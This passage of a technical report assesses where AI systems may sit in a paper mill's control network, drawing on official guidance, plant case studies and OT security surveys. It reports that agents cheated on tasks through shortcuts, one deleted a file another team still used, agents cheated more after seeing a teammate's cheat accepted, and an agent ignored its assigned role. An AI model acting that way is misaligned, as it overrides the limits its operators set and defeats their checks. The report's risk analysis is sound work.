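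The word "non-sensitive" may rule out more than the mill expects. The maintenance agent might need logic diagrams, network diagrams or an equipment inventory to diagnose a pump fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC list all three as engineering data that is highly valuable to attackers. An agent that reads them is doing sensitive work even if it can't change anything. The mill could start the agent on manuals and ordinary fault records, and decide separately whether to give it access to engineering drawings.

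The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By these criteria, drafting a work order to inspect a pump is low-risk, since a supervisor can reject it. Proposing a new boiler pressure is also class 2, but it is not low-risk, because a bad proposal could do much more damage if a careless reviewer approved it.

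ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have gone further than the advice allows. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. Combined with the limit on tasks, this means giving an agent more freedom within low-risk work, since a good record on work orders does not show that it can handle boiler settings.

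### Why place AI by its kind?

A rule based on the kind of AI system takes little work to apply and makes auditing easier. The mill can usually tell from a supplier's documents whether a product contains a language model, but finding out everything the product could do to the boiler may take weeks. If the policy bans language models below Level 4, an auditor who finds one on a control-room server can identify the breach without understanding the boiler.

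Kinds of AI system also differ in how fast they respond, how easily engineers can verify them, and how exposed they are to planted instructions. An engineer who knows only that a product is a language model already has good reasons not to let it control a valve.

But not all of these reasons support a boundary between Levels 3 and 4. A language model is too slow for Level 1 and some jobs at Level 2, but fast enough for many at Level 3. The difficulty of verifying language models is a better reason to exclude them from Level 3, but large neural networks are also hard to verify, and the rule allows them because they are predictive models.

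### Where kind and level mislead

The rule uses a system's kind to predict its behaviour, but systems of the same kind can behave very differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking a shortcut that satisfies a check or a literal instruction but defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

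Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model behind the agent | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, but the placement rule would treat all seven agents alike. Models from the same company also differ widely, so a policy that approves a supplier without specifying models would be too loose.

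The exact figures are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate might be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, but the range does not come near the rates at the bottom of the table. A low cheating rate also does not guarantee good results on other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in data. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

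An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. If several of the mill's agents shared a maintenance log, testing each one alone could miss this effect.

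The rule also uses level as a proxy for consequence, which can fail even when an agent has no connection to the plant. Suppose the mill tests its boiler trip every year, and the trip fails on one demand in 1,000. An agent that manages the maintenance calendar notices that the test interrupts production and moves it to every second year. Hidden faults now go unnoticed about twice as long on average, so the trip fails on roughly one demand in 500. The agent runs on an office server and sends nothing to the boiler, but it has roughly doubled the risk of a dangerous overpressure. The authority scale would also miss this risk, so the mill should let only people schedule safety tests.

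### A coarse rule when testing is weak

The mill probably can't measure each agent's behaviour reliably. If it could, these objections would be decisive. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter evaluation results, and that agents may behave differently when tested. They conclude that gaps in current methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. NIST says that cheating on agent benchmarks is already becoming a problem for evaluators. Gray Swan's scenarios also weren't trials in a paper mill, so a score of 0.8% on them may not hold for boiler maintenance.

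Even the best score would be poor for direct control. If an agent handled 50 jobs a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat about twice every five days. A supervisor could catch a bad work order before anyone acted on it, but there may be no time to catch a bad command to the boiler.

Some of the rule's mistakes are also more harmful than others. Operators lose some convenience if it keeps a reliable language model out of the control room, but someone could be hurt if an unreliable neural network is allowed to adjust the boiler because the rule places predictive models near the process. The rule is therefore a good reason to refuse a system when good evidence is missing, but a poor reason to approve one. The mill can keep language models and agents away from direct control by default and still require evidence for any model that acts at Levels 1 to 3.

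### What EU law adds

Plants in the European Union will have some legal duties under the EU AI Act. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. Organisations that use these systems also have duties.

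The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product.

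The delay gives time for the necessary standards and support measures, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). An operator buying a system now should still ask the supplier how it will comply, because industrial equipment bought in 2026 will probably still be running in 2028.

These categories depend on the AI's purpose, not on its Purdue level. A model that a waterworks uses to prevent dangerous pressure in its pipes could be covered wherever the model runs. The mill makes steam for its own use, so its boiler probably falls outside the infrastructure category. That could change if the mill began selling heat to the town's heating network.

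The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as the mill's paper machine. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a camera system that stops the rollers when a hand comes too close and keeps learning from what it sees. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether a model that stopped learning before delivery counts. The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, so machine builders should check the amended Act before relying on the August 2028 date.

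### A default table

The table below is this report's inference and has no official status. It combines the levels in the joint OT guidance, the task limit in the joint agent guidance, the technology classes in TR 5469 and the authority scale. Levels refer to where the system runs. "No" means the mill should refuse unless its engineers can justify a written exception.

| Kind of AI | Classes 0 and 1: read or advise | Class 2: propose changes | Class 3: change setpoints within fixed limits | Classes 4 and 5: change logic, limits or safety systems |
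|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Levels 1 to 5 | Levels 2 to 5 | Treat the model and the program that acts on its output as a learned controller | No |
| Learned controller | Levels 1 to 3, beside the existing controller and without sending commands | Levels 2 and 3 | Levels 2 and 3, if a conventional controller stays in charge of the loop and the technology is class I or II | No |
| Language model | Levels 4 and 5, on exported data and never for safety decisions | Treat it as an agent | No | No |
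| Agent | Levels 4 and 5, on non-sensitive exported data and never for safety decisions | Levels 4 and 5, for low-risk tasks only | No | No |

To use the table, the mill finds the row for the kind of AI and the column for the authority the job requires. If a product combines several kinds, the mill uses the strictest row that applies. A model in a safety system must also meet the functional safety requirements, whatever its authority class.

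The pump predictor can start at Level 3, where it warns operators. The learned controller can start by running alongside the boiler's existing controls, so engineers can compare its suggestions with what the PLC does. It should not send setpoints until engineers can show that its technology is at least class II. The maintenance agent can draft work orders at Level 4, but under the table it may not have a login for programming the PLC. Autonomous defence software can start by reporting suspicious traffic, but it needs an exception before it may block connections to the boiler.

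A language model that explains alarms in the control room is a harder case because operators would probably consult it most when something was going wrong, though it would have only class 1 authority and they might find it useful. By default, the mill should keep it at Level 4 and use it to review past alarms. If the engineers want it in the control room, they have to explain in their exception how operators will make safety decisions without relying on its answers.

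## Compare the job with what AI has already done in control roles

The default table gives the mill a starting point for each kind of AI, based mostly on official advice and how the technology works. Engineers can check it against experience by asking whether anyone has given a similar system the same authority, and what happened. They need to know what the AI could change, who or what could overrule it, how long it ran, and how the result compares with the previous method.

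They also need to know where the AI ran. In a simulation, software calculates how the process would respond, so a mistake does no damage, and the AI faces only the faults that the simulation's designers included. On a laboratory bench the equipment is real but small, and somebody is usually watching. Only a working plant has worn valves, changing weather and night shifts. The cases below begin with advice (class 1) and end with systems that can rewrite control logic or interrupt control (class 4). No AI system in these cases had authority over a safety system.

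### Advice in the control room

Suppliers now sell advisory AI as part of ordinary control systems. In July 2026, the US automation company Emerson added AI agents to Ovation, its control system for power stations and waterworks. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports Emerson's claim that the agents help operators resolve issues faster. A mill considering them should ask how quickly operators resolved issues with and without the agents, and how often the agents' advice was wrong.

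Yokogawa (2026), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced a new version of its CENTUM system in November with two AI functions. One, AI Estimation, is a predictive model. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary written by AI, describes it as a software sensor that estimates a concentration or a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. AI Estimation runs on a separate station and displays how much each input contributed to the estimate. It has class 1 authority as long as operators only read the estimate and no control loop uses it.

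ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, wanted a learned controller to set two valves on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. As one stage of the project, the company had the controller advise operators in the live plant. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and typing the settings they accepted into the DCS. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, said this long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. Another plant would learn most from knowing what share of the recommendations the operators rejected, and why.

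Although the controller recommended exact valve settings in those months, it had only class 1 authority because a person made every change by hand. ENEOS then moved directly to class 3, and it describes no class 2 stage in which the controller prepared each change for an operator to accept with a click. Typing takes longer than clicking, but it makes operators look at each number, which suits a trial meant to find strange recommendations.

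### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the steam the column needed. They adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. The plant had tried to automate this with its DCS and with advanced process control, which is software that coordinates several control loops, but both failed because of changes in the weather and other disturbances. Sakura said ENEOS deliberately chose a job that still needed frequent operator work and left alone the loops that conventional controllers already handled well.

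The learned controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning method that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The two companies started the project in August 2020 and gave the AI direct control 17 months later. They first built a simulator from plant data, in which the controller learned by trial and error. Engineers then examined its actions and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. The six months of typed recommendations came next.

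Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller set the valve positions itself within rule-based limits, which corresponds to class 3. The interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions), safety systems and DCS alarms stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over during the 35 days, and all of the column's product met its specification.

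After scheduled maintenance, ENEOS installed a more stable version in April 2022. It ran for almost a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock, before Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS announced its official adoption. By September 2026 the plant had used AI control for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Sakura. ENEOS reports that the plant uses about 40% less steam than it did under manual control. A mill whose boiler already has good automatic controls should expect a smaller saving, because the Yokkaichi plant's earlier steam use was with people adjusting valves by hand.

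In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, ENEOS staff put the reliability of the current model at 100%. The record is good, but it cannot establish 100% reliability. If faults occur at random at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none during a period T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A period without faults therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that faults occur less than once every T/3 on average. That means less than once every 12 days for the 35-day run, and less than once every 16 months for four years. The four-year figure also assumes that the model didn't change, but ENEOS has kept refining it.

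A rate of less than one fault every 16 months may be acceptable for a controller backed by alarms, interlocks and a separate safety system, but it would be far too weak as evidence for the safety system itself. Sakura makes the same distinction and says the AI model was "never the only safety barrier".

The mill's boiler also responds faster than the column. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. People used to adjust the column every 15 minutes, so there was time for such a call. A wrong fuel or air command can affect the boiler's flame within seconds, so the mill's operators would need permission in advance to stop the AI whenever they were in doubt, and automatic limits would have to take over much of what people did at Yokkaichi. Both controllers are in class 3 on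 the authority scale, which does not account for this difference in speed.

### Data centres, a gas plant and a standard product

Google has used AI to control cooling in its data centres for longer than ENEOS has used it to control its column. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google DeepMind described a system that takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the best action that satisfies its safety constraints. The AI runs in the cloud, and the data centre's own control system checks each action before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and ordinary rules then take over. Google DeepMind reported energy savings of around 30% on average after the first months.

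The networks in this system only make predictions, but they are part of a chain that acts on the equipment, so the default table treats the chain as a learned controller. The AI has class 3 authority if the local check only compares each action with fixed limits, and class 2 if the check can also refuse an action on other grounds, which would make it a gate. The system is also a real example of cloud AI commanding physical equipment.

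In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had commissioned several "autonomous control AI agents" at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They are learned controllers that use FKDPP, the method used at Yokkaichi, so they belong in a different row of the default table from agents built on language models. They control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas.

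Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the company introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Cook (2025) reports 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use, but these figures are early because the installation was still under detailed evaluation. Using more than one learned controller, as at Fadhili, also adds a problem that limits on each controller separately would not catch. Two controllers can each stay within their own limits and still disturb each other, for example if one raises a flow while the other is trying to reduce the pressure that flow causes.

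The new version of CENTUM makes the same technology much easier to obtain. Its second AI function, AI Control, is a standard feature and went on sale on 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA, it runs as a block inside the field control station, the computer that executes the control loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens like a conventional loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could eventually have a learned controller available at Level 1.

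The default table allows learned controllers to change setpoints only from Levels 2 and 3, with a conventional controller in charge of the loop, so a plant would need a written exception to use AI Control in this way. Granting one is reasonable in that a block inside the field controller does not depend on the network above it, and a conventional algorithm in the same device could take over if the plant has configured one. But a plant that buys AI Control as a standard feature does not automatically get what made Yokkaichi work, including an accurate simulator, limits chosen for that column and half a year of review by its operators, so the exception should require all three.

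### Language models connected to digital twins

Language models have a much shorter record in control. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) connects them to equipment through digital twins, which are software copies that stay synchronised with the equipment. The digital twin gives the language model agent a description of the system, including current sensor readings, and provides services, which are functions the agent can call to operate the equipment.

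A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the system's state from the twin, plans the steps and answers in a fixed format that other software can process. The twin translates the answer into operations on the equipment. Xia built prototypes for planning production steps, responding to events, choosing parameters through simulation and generating digital models of equipment. Xia reports high rates of executable plans and correct commands, and says the prototypes automated a substantial part of the manual work.

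The agent's authority depends on the services that the twin offers. An agent that can only choose a conveyor speed between two fixed values has class 3 authority, whereas one that can call a service to write to any PLC register has class 4. The fixed format does not limit this authority, because a correctly formatted command can still set a dangerous boiler pressure.

Xia names three limitations: the dependence on precise digital representations, the computing power that language models need, and the continued need for people to intervene in safety-critical conditions. The first would be a problem in an old paper mill. If a contractor replaces a pump and nobody updates the digital twin, the agent will plan for the old pump, and a reviewer who checks the plan against the same twin may not notice the mistake.

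### Agents that write and install the control program

*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) proposed giving agents a larger role, with class 4 authority by design. In an ordinary plant, engineers choose the controllers and decide what they can do, and any AI works inside that arrangement. In the proposed system, agents work out which functions a task needs, write the control program, prepare a computer to run it and install it. When the task changes, they revise the program.

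The researchers tried the idea on a real sorting bench at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, with a robot arm, a conveyor, a camera and two light sensors. One agent was responsible for the whole task, one for the robot and one for the camera. In the first trial, two agents produced a program that placed blocks in storage positions in a fixed order. In the second, the camera agent joined them and the program sorted blocks by colour or shape. A later version of the program picked up only the cubes and let everything else pass.

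The agents do their reasoning before the program runs, and the program follows fixed logic on a small computer. A model that is too slow to move a valve directly can therefore still write a program that does, which removes one of the usual objections to using language models near the process. A placement rule based only on where the language model runs would not account for this, since the agent could run in an office while its program ran at Level 1.

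Configured permissions restricted what the agents could use, and an operator answered questions and confirmed conditions at the bench. The agents compiled and tested their programs themselves, so these checks would not count as a gate. Liu and colleagues wanted to test whether the approach was feasible. They document completed sorting tasks with logs and video but give no success rates, so the mill cannot estimate from these trials how often such a program would be wrong.

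The failures they describe are more informative than the successes. The instructions gave all robot operations to the robot agent, but the agent in charge of the whole task wrote the motion code itself and handed the work over only after an explicit reminder. At the mill, telling an agent to leave the boiler's logic to the engineers would likewise not prevent it from changing that logic if it has the login.

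The agents also needed help finding a fault. When messages from the sensor module kept failing an error check, the agent in charge first suspected wrong communication settings. Someone outside the system asked it to inspect the raw data, and it then found that its own program was reading only five bytes of a six-byte reply. The delay did little harm on a bench, but on a live boiler, an agent that kept changing communication settings when the fault was in its own code could leave the operators without readings.

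Another error was to assume that a command had already had its physical effect. According to an installation report, the program would not miss a sensor signal while it waited for the camera, because it had already sent the conveyor a stop command. The program did send that command first, but whether a block could still pass the sensor depended on how quickly the belt stopped, which nobody could determine from the code. The same mistake at the mill would be to treat a command to close the fuel valve as proof that the valve had closed.

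In September 2026, an experiment by the security company Forescout showed that errors in AI-assisted work can permanently disable a controller even when nobody intends to damage it.

### A security tool that can restart the process

Security software can also gain control of a process, as in the autonomous defence mentioned in the joint OT guidance. At KTH in Stockholm, Le and Stadler (2026, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*) trained a tool that responds to intruders by resetting parts of a plant. It is a learned controller in this report's terms, because it was trained by reinforcement learning and outputs actions.

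The plant in the study has three supervisory computers and two PLCs that each control a water tank. Every 30 seconds, the tool reads six counts of data packets crossing parts of the network and estimates from them how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing or, without a person's approval, reset one of the supervisory computers, one of the tank processes, or all of the supervisory and control equipment together. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its login details and network address, which shuts the intruder out but may interrupt the process.

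The tool gets no data on the water level in the tanks. It decides whether to interrupt a process without information about what the process is doing, so at the mill it might restart the feedwater controls while the boiler is at full load.

What it does know about interruptions is a number that the researchers chose. During training, the tool tried to keep its total cost as low as possible, with costs such as these:

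| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| An intruder controls a supervisory computer and has learned how it commands the PLCs | 3.5 for each 30-second period |
| An intruder has tampered with a tank | 10 for each 30-second period |
| The tool resets one supervisory computer | 2 |
| The tool resets one tank process | 3 |
| The tool resets everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler compared the tool with a simple rule that uses the same costs. The rule resets a tank process once the expected cost of tampering is higher than the cost of a reset. Tampering has a cost of 10 and a reset has a cost of 3, so the rule resets the process when the estimated chance of tampering passes 30%. If a reset cost 9 instead, the rule would wait until the chance passed 90%. These costs determine how readily software may stop production, so at the mill the people who run the boiler should set them together with the security team.

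The results come entirely from software. Le and Stadler trained the tool in a simulation, using traffic measured over 14 days on an emulated plant in which programs stood in for the computers, the PLCs and the tanks. They then tested it on the emulated plant against three attack strategies, with 20 runs of 100 periods each. The best version had lower costs than the simple rule in simulation, and on the emulated plant it performed nearly as well as a version that had full information about the intruder's actions.

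Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best version of the method estimates how far the intruder has got by using a model of the intruder's behaviour, which a real plant would not have. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety or tested the method on other plants and types of attack. They plan to try it on an industrial testbed and add safety constraints there.

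The design doesn't limit how often the tool may interrupt the process, so class 4 is the prudent rating, as it was for software that can block any connection to the boiler. Under the default table, the tool would not be given that authority. Pogorelec suggests using only the research's estimate of the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer, and showing it to staff. That would be class 1 and would not need reinforcement learning. The mill could get most of the benefit this way, because the people reading the estimate could also look at the boiler.

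### Which combinations have evidence behind them

The next table sorts these cases by kind of AI and authority class. It also includes the hydrogen predictor by Flehmig and colleagues and the general description of current practice in the joint OT guidance. Language models and agents share a row because a language model that proposes changes counts as an agent in the default table.

| Kind of AI | Classes 0 and 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Classes 4 and 5 |
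|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Field: typical practice, according to the joint OT guidance. Laboratory: hydrogen predictor | No case | Counts as a learned controller once a program acts on its output | No case |
| Learned controller | Field: six months of recommendations at Yokkaichi | No case | Field: Yokkaichi, Fadhili, data-centre cooling | Class 4: emulation and simulation only (KTH security tool). Class 5: no case |
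| Language model or agent | On sale (Emerson), with only a general claim of benefit | No case | Prototypes only (Stuttgart), if the twin's services have fixed limits | Class 4: one laboratory bench (Shenzhen). Class 5: no case |

Field evidence for AI that acts on a process is therefore limited to learned controllers in class 3. The published placement rule has no clear place for learned controllers. Its caution about language models seems better founded, since nobody in these cases let one control a working plant.

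The empty column for class 2 matters because the default table relies on class 2 for agents, such as the one that drafts the mill's work orders. That choice is based on reasoning about how gates should work, not on a measured trial in a plant. Some companies probably use agents this way but have not published the results. Until they do, the mill should collect its own figures from the first day, especially how often supervisors reject a draft and how often a bad draft gets through.

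Even the field evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Yokogawa sells the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, ENEOS is its showcase customer, and Google described its own system. Vendors report successes more readily than failures, and they seldom announce projects that never get past the simulator. The three good results could have come from three attempts or from thirty, and the mill would have reason to be less confident if it was thirty.

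The mill can reduce this uncertainty by asking the supplier of its learned controller how many customers have started such a project, how many still have the AI in control, and for what share of operating hours the AI was switched on. Operators tend to switch off a controller they distrust, so a low share can be a sign of problems that never appeared in an incident report. The mill should also ask to speak to a customer who stopped using the product, and to one whose process reacts within seconds, as the mill's boiler does. If the supplier can name only plants with slow processes, the mill should treat its own project as a first trial and plan the review period accordingly.

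## Check that the boundaries between levels still hold

The default table keeps language models and agents at Levels 4 and 5, on the assumption that office software cannot reach the boiler unless somebody deliberately gives it access. In many plants that assumption is out of date. Over the past few decades, owners have connected plant networks to office networks and the internet, which engineers call IT and OT convergence. A mill can add these connections one at a time for twenty years, each for a good reason, and never redraw its network diagram. Before managers place an AI system by level, they need to find out which boundaries on the diagram still exist in the network.

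### Four changes that opened the boundaries

Remote maintenance is the most familiar change. Suppliers who once sent a technician now often log in from their own offices. They usually use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a distant laptop work as if it were on the plant's own network. The mill's diagram still shows a firewall between the plant and the internet, but anyone with the VPN password can get through it.

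Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 professionals for the training institute SANS. Half of the incidents they reported involved unauthorised access from outside, yet only 13% of organisations had fully introduced advanced controls such as recording remote sessions. The first figure comes from only about 70 people, the 22% of respondents who reported an incident. Dragos (2025), a company that sells OT security, notes in its digest of the survey that 31% of organisations had no central list of their remote access points, so they would have to find those points before they could draw an accurate diagram.

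Shared logins remove a boundary without any new network connection. Many companies keep all staff accounts in one directory, and if the plant's servers accept those accounts, a password stolen in the office also works in the control room. The two networks are still nominally separate, and the firewall may even work as designed, because the account is valid and the connection is permitted. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of the SANS survey, the theft of logins shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31%.

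CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from Poland's national cyber incident team, describes how this happened at a large heat and power plant in 2025. Remote staff had to connect through jump hosts, which are computers that control access to other machines. But the remote access portal had stored the jump host's login details for some users, so anyone who got into the portal could log in to the jump host with a click. The attackers later obtained privileged directory accounts and could move through the organisation's systems without restriction. When they ran a program to destroy data, security software on the computers stopped it.

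Cloud data services are harder to judge from a diagram, because a connection drawn as an arrow out of the plant may carry data both ways. If the mill sends boiler readings to a supplier for analysis, the same connection may bring back software updates or new settings, unless the mill uses one-way transfer equipment. Only 17% of Christopher's respondents reported no cloud use in their OT or IT networks, and 13% had fully integrated cloud monitoring. The question also covered office networks, so the result does not mean that 83% of plants send control data to the cloud.

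Some cloud services have no obvious place on the diagram. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues give the example of aggregators, companies that coordinate many small solar plants and batteries over the internet. An aggregator's messages cross several Purdue levels and bypass the usual OT boundaries, although its computers don't belong to any of the plants it coordinates.

The last of the four is sensors that report straight to upper levels. Suppose a supplier fits the mill's feedwater pump with vibration sensors and a small gateway that has its own SIM card. The readings leave over the mobile network, pass through the supplier's cloud and come back through the office network, although the diagram shows them going from Level 0 through the plant network to the failure predictor at Level 3. The readings do no harm on this route. But if an electrician also plugs the gateway into the plant network, perhaps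 to collect a few temperatures from the PLC, the mill has a second entrance that its firewall does not cover.

### Counting exposed devices

Researchers can count some of these gaps from outside. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 OT devices that anyone on the internet could contact. They searched for fifteen protocols common in OT using Shodan, a service that continually contacts internet addresses and stores the replies.

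The count has errors in both directions. Some of the devices are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers, and Shodan recognises only known types of decoy. The fifteen protocols also include some for building automation and ship navigation, so many of the devices may control lights or report a vessel's position. On the other side, devices on unusual ports are easy to miss, and no search of the public internet can find a controller that is reachable only through a supplier's VPN or a private mobile network.

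Such counts depend heavily on definitions. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, counts nearly 20 million "OT-related" devices visible on the internet, almost 300 times as many as Rodda and Mavroudis found. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, so it benefits from a large number. Rodda and Mavroudis, who work at a government defence laboratory and a research institute, define their search more narrowly and publish their queries, so their figure is the better one to quote. Neither figure gives the share of plants that are exposed, because nobody knows the total number of devices under either definition.

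Boundaries inside an organisation are just as uncertain. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). OT devices often shared a segment with other enterprise equipment. Machines in one segment can usually communicate without passing a firewall, so placing them at different levels on a diagram does not separate them. Forescout is also a vendor, and its customers may not be typical.

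In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were already looking for such gaps. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who use internet scanning services to search for exposed controllers. They then use AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and program, and disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The targeted models include Siemens safety controllers. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, gives the warning's number as AA26-231A.

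The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation but no disruption, and they do not say how many controllers are exposed. Their most useful point for the mill is that owners "may not realize that their systems are exposed" when an outside company has remote access to the controllers. The agencies also say that AI greatly reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, so a forgotten connection that nobody has bothered to exploit in ten years is less safe than its record suggests.

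### Where incidents begin

The best recent evidence on incidents is the 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners. Over the previous year, 34% of their organisations had at least one OT cyber incident, up from 22% in the 2025 survey, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime. Part of the rise could come from a change in who answered, since the 2026 sample was twice as large.

An earlier SANS survey covered first entry points directly. CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat* reports that 58% of respondents named a compromise of IT as a leading route into OT, 33% named devices accessible from the internet, and 27% named portable equipment such as suppliers' laptops and USB drives. The article's headline presents the first figure as 58% of all breaches, but respondents were not counting breaches and could evidently name more than one route.

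Dragos' *Launched* (2026) explains that the company bases its annual report on its own monitoring products, consulting work and incident cases, so its clients are not a random sample of plants. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, the first sign in 30% of Dragos' 2025 cases was that operating staff noticed something odd, and in many cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attack was the cause. Dragos also found that the disruption often came through machines at the boundary, such as servers that store plant data or run engineering software. The mill would probably install its pump predictor on a server of this kind, so even a class 1 system should run on a well-protected host.

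Estimates of how often attacks succeed vary widely. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026) reports, from a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders, that 58% of operators had an attack that affected their operations within a year. That is much higher than the 34% in the SANS survey, and Claroty sells protection for such systems. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts only publicly recorded incidents with physical consequences in heavy industry and critical infrastructure. It finds that they fell from 76 in 2024 to 57 in 2025, a decline that Waterfall, also a vendor, has no commercial reason to invent.

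These results can all be true, because most attacks on plants never become public, and most of those that cause trouble do not lead to damage or long stoppages. The surveys are good evidence that boundaries often fail, but they cannot be used to calculate the probability that the mill's own boundaries will fail.

### Triton: a safety system within reach

In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the safety system. They used it to install malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that some controllers detected an inconsistency in their own program and shut the process down. The attackers probably hadn't intended the shutdown, which exposed them.

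The plant's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary controllers, but attackers could reach the safety workstation over the network, and somebody had left the safety controllers' physical key switch in the position that allows program changes. A diagram with separate boxes for control and safety would have looked correct despite both problems.

If the mill's burner safety controller is reachable in the same way, any AI system that can run commands on the control network may have class 5 authority, the top of the scale, even though nobody decided to grant it.

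### Colonial Pipeline: a boundary nobody could vouch for

In May 2021, a ransomware group broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group got in through an old VPN account that needed only a password. The company then shut down the pipeline for about five days. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that staff did this to keep the malware from spreading to the pipeline's controls.

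Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the control systems, so the boundary between office and pipeline may have held. But the operators could not be sure of that on the morning of the attack, so the boundary was of little use to them. Plants can also depend on the office for routine information. If the mill's orders, labels and delivery papers all come from Level 4, the paper machine may have to stop soon after the office systems do, even if every controller still works.

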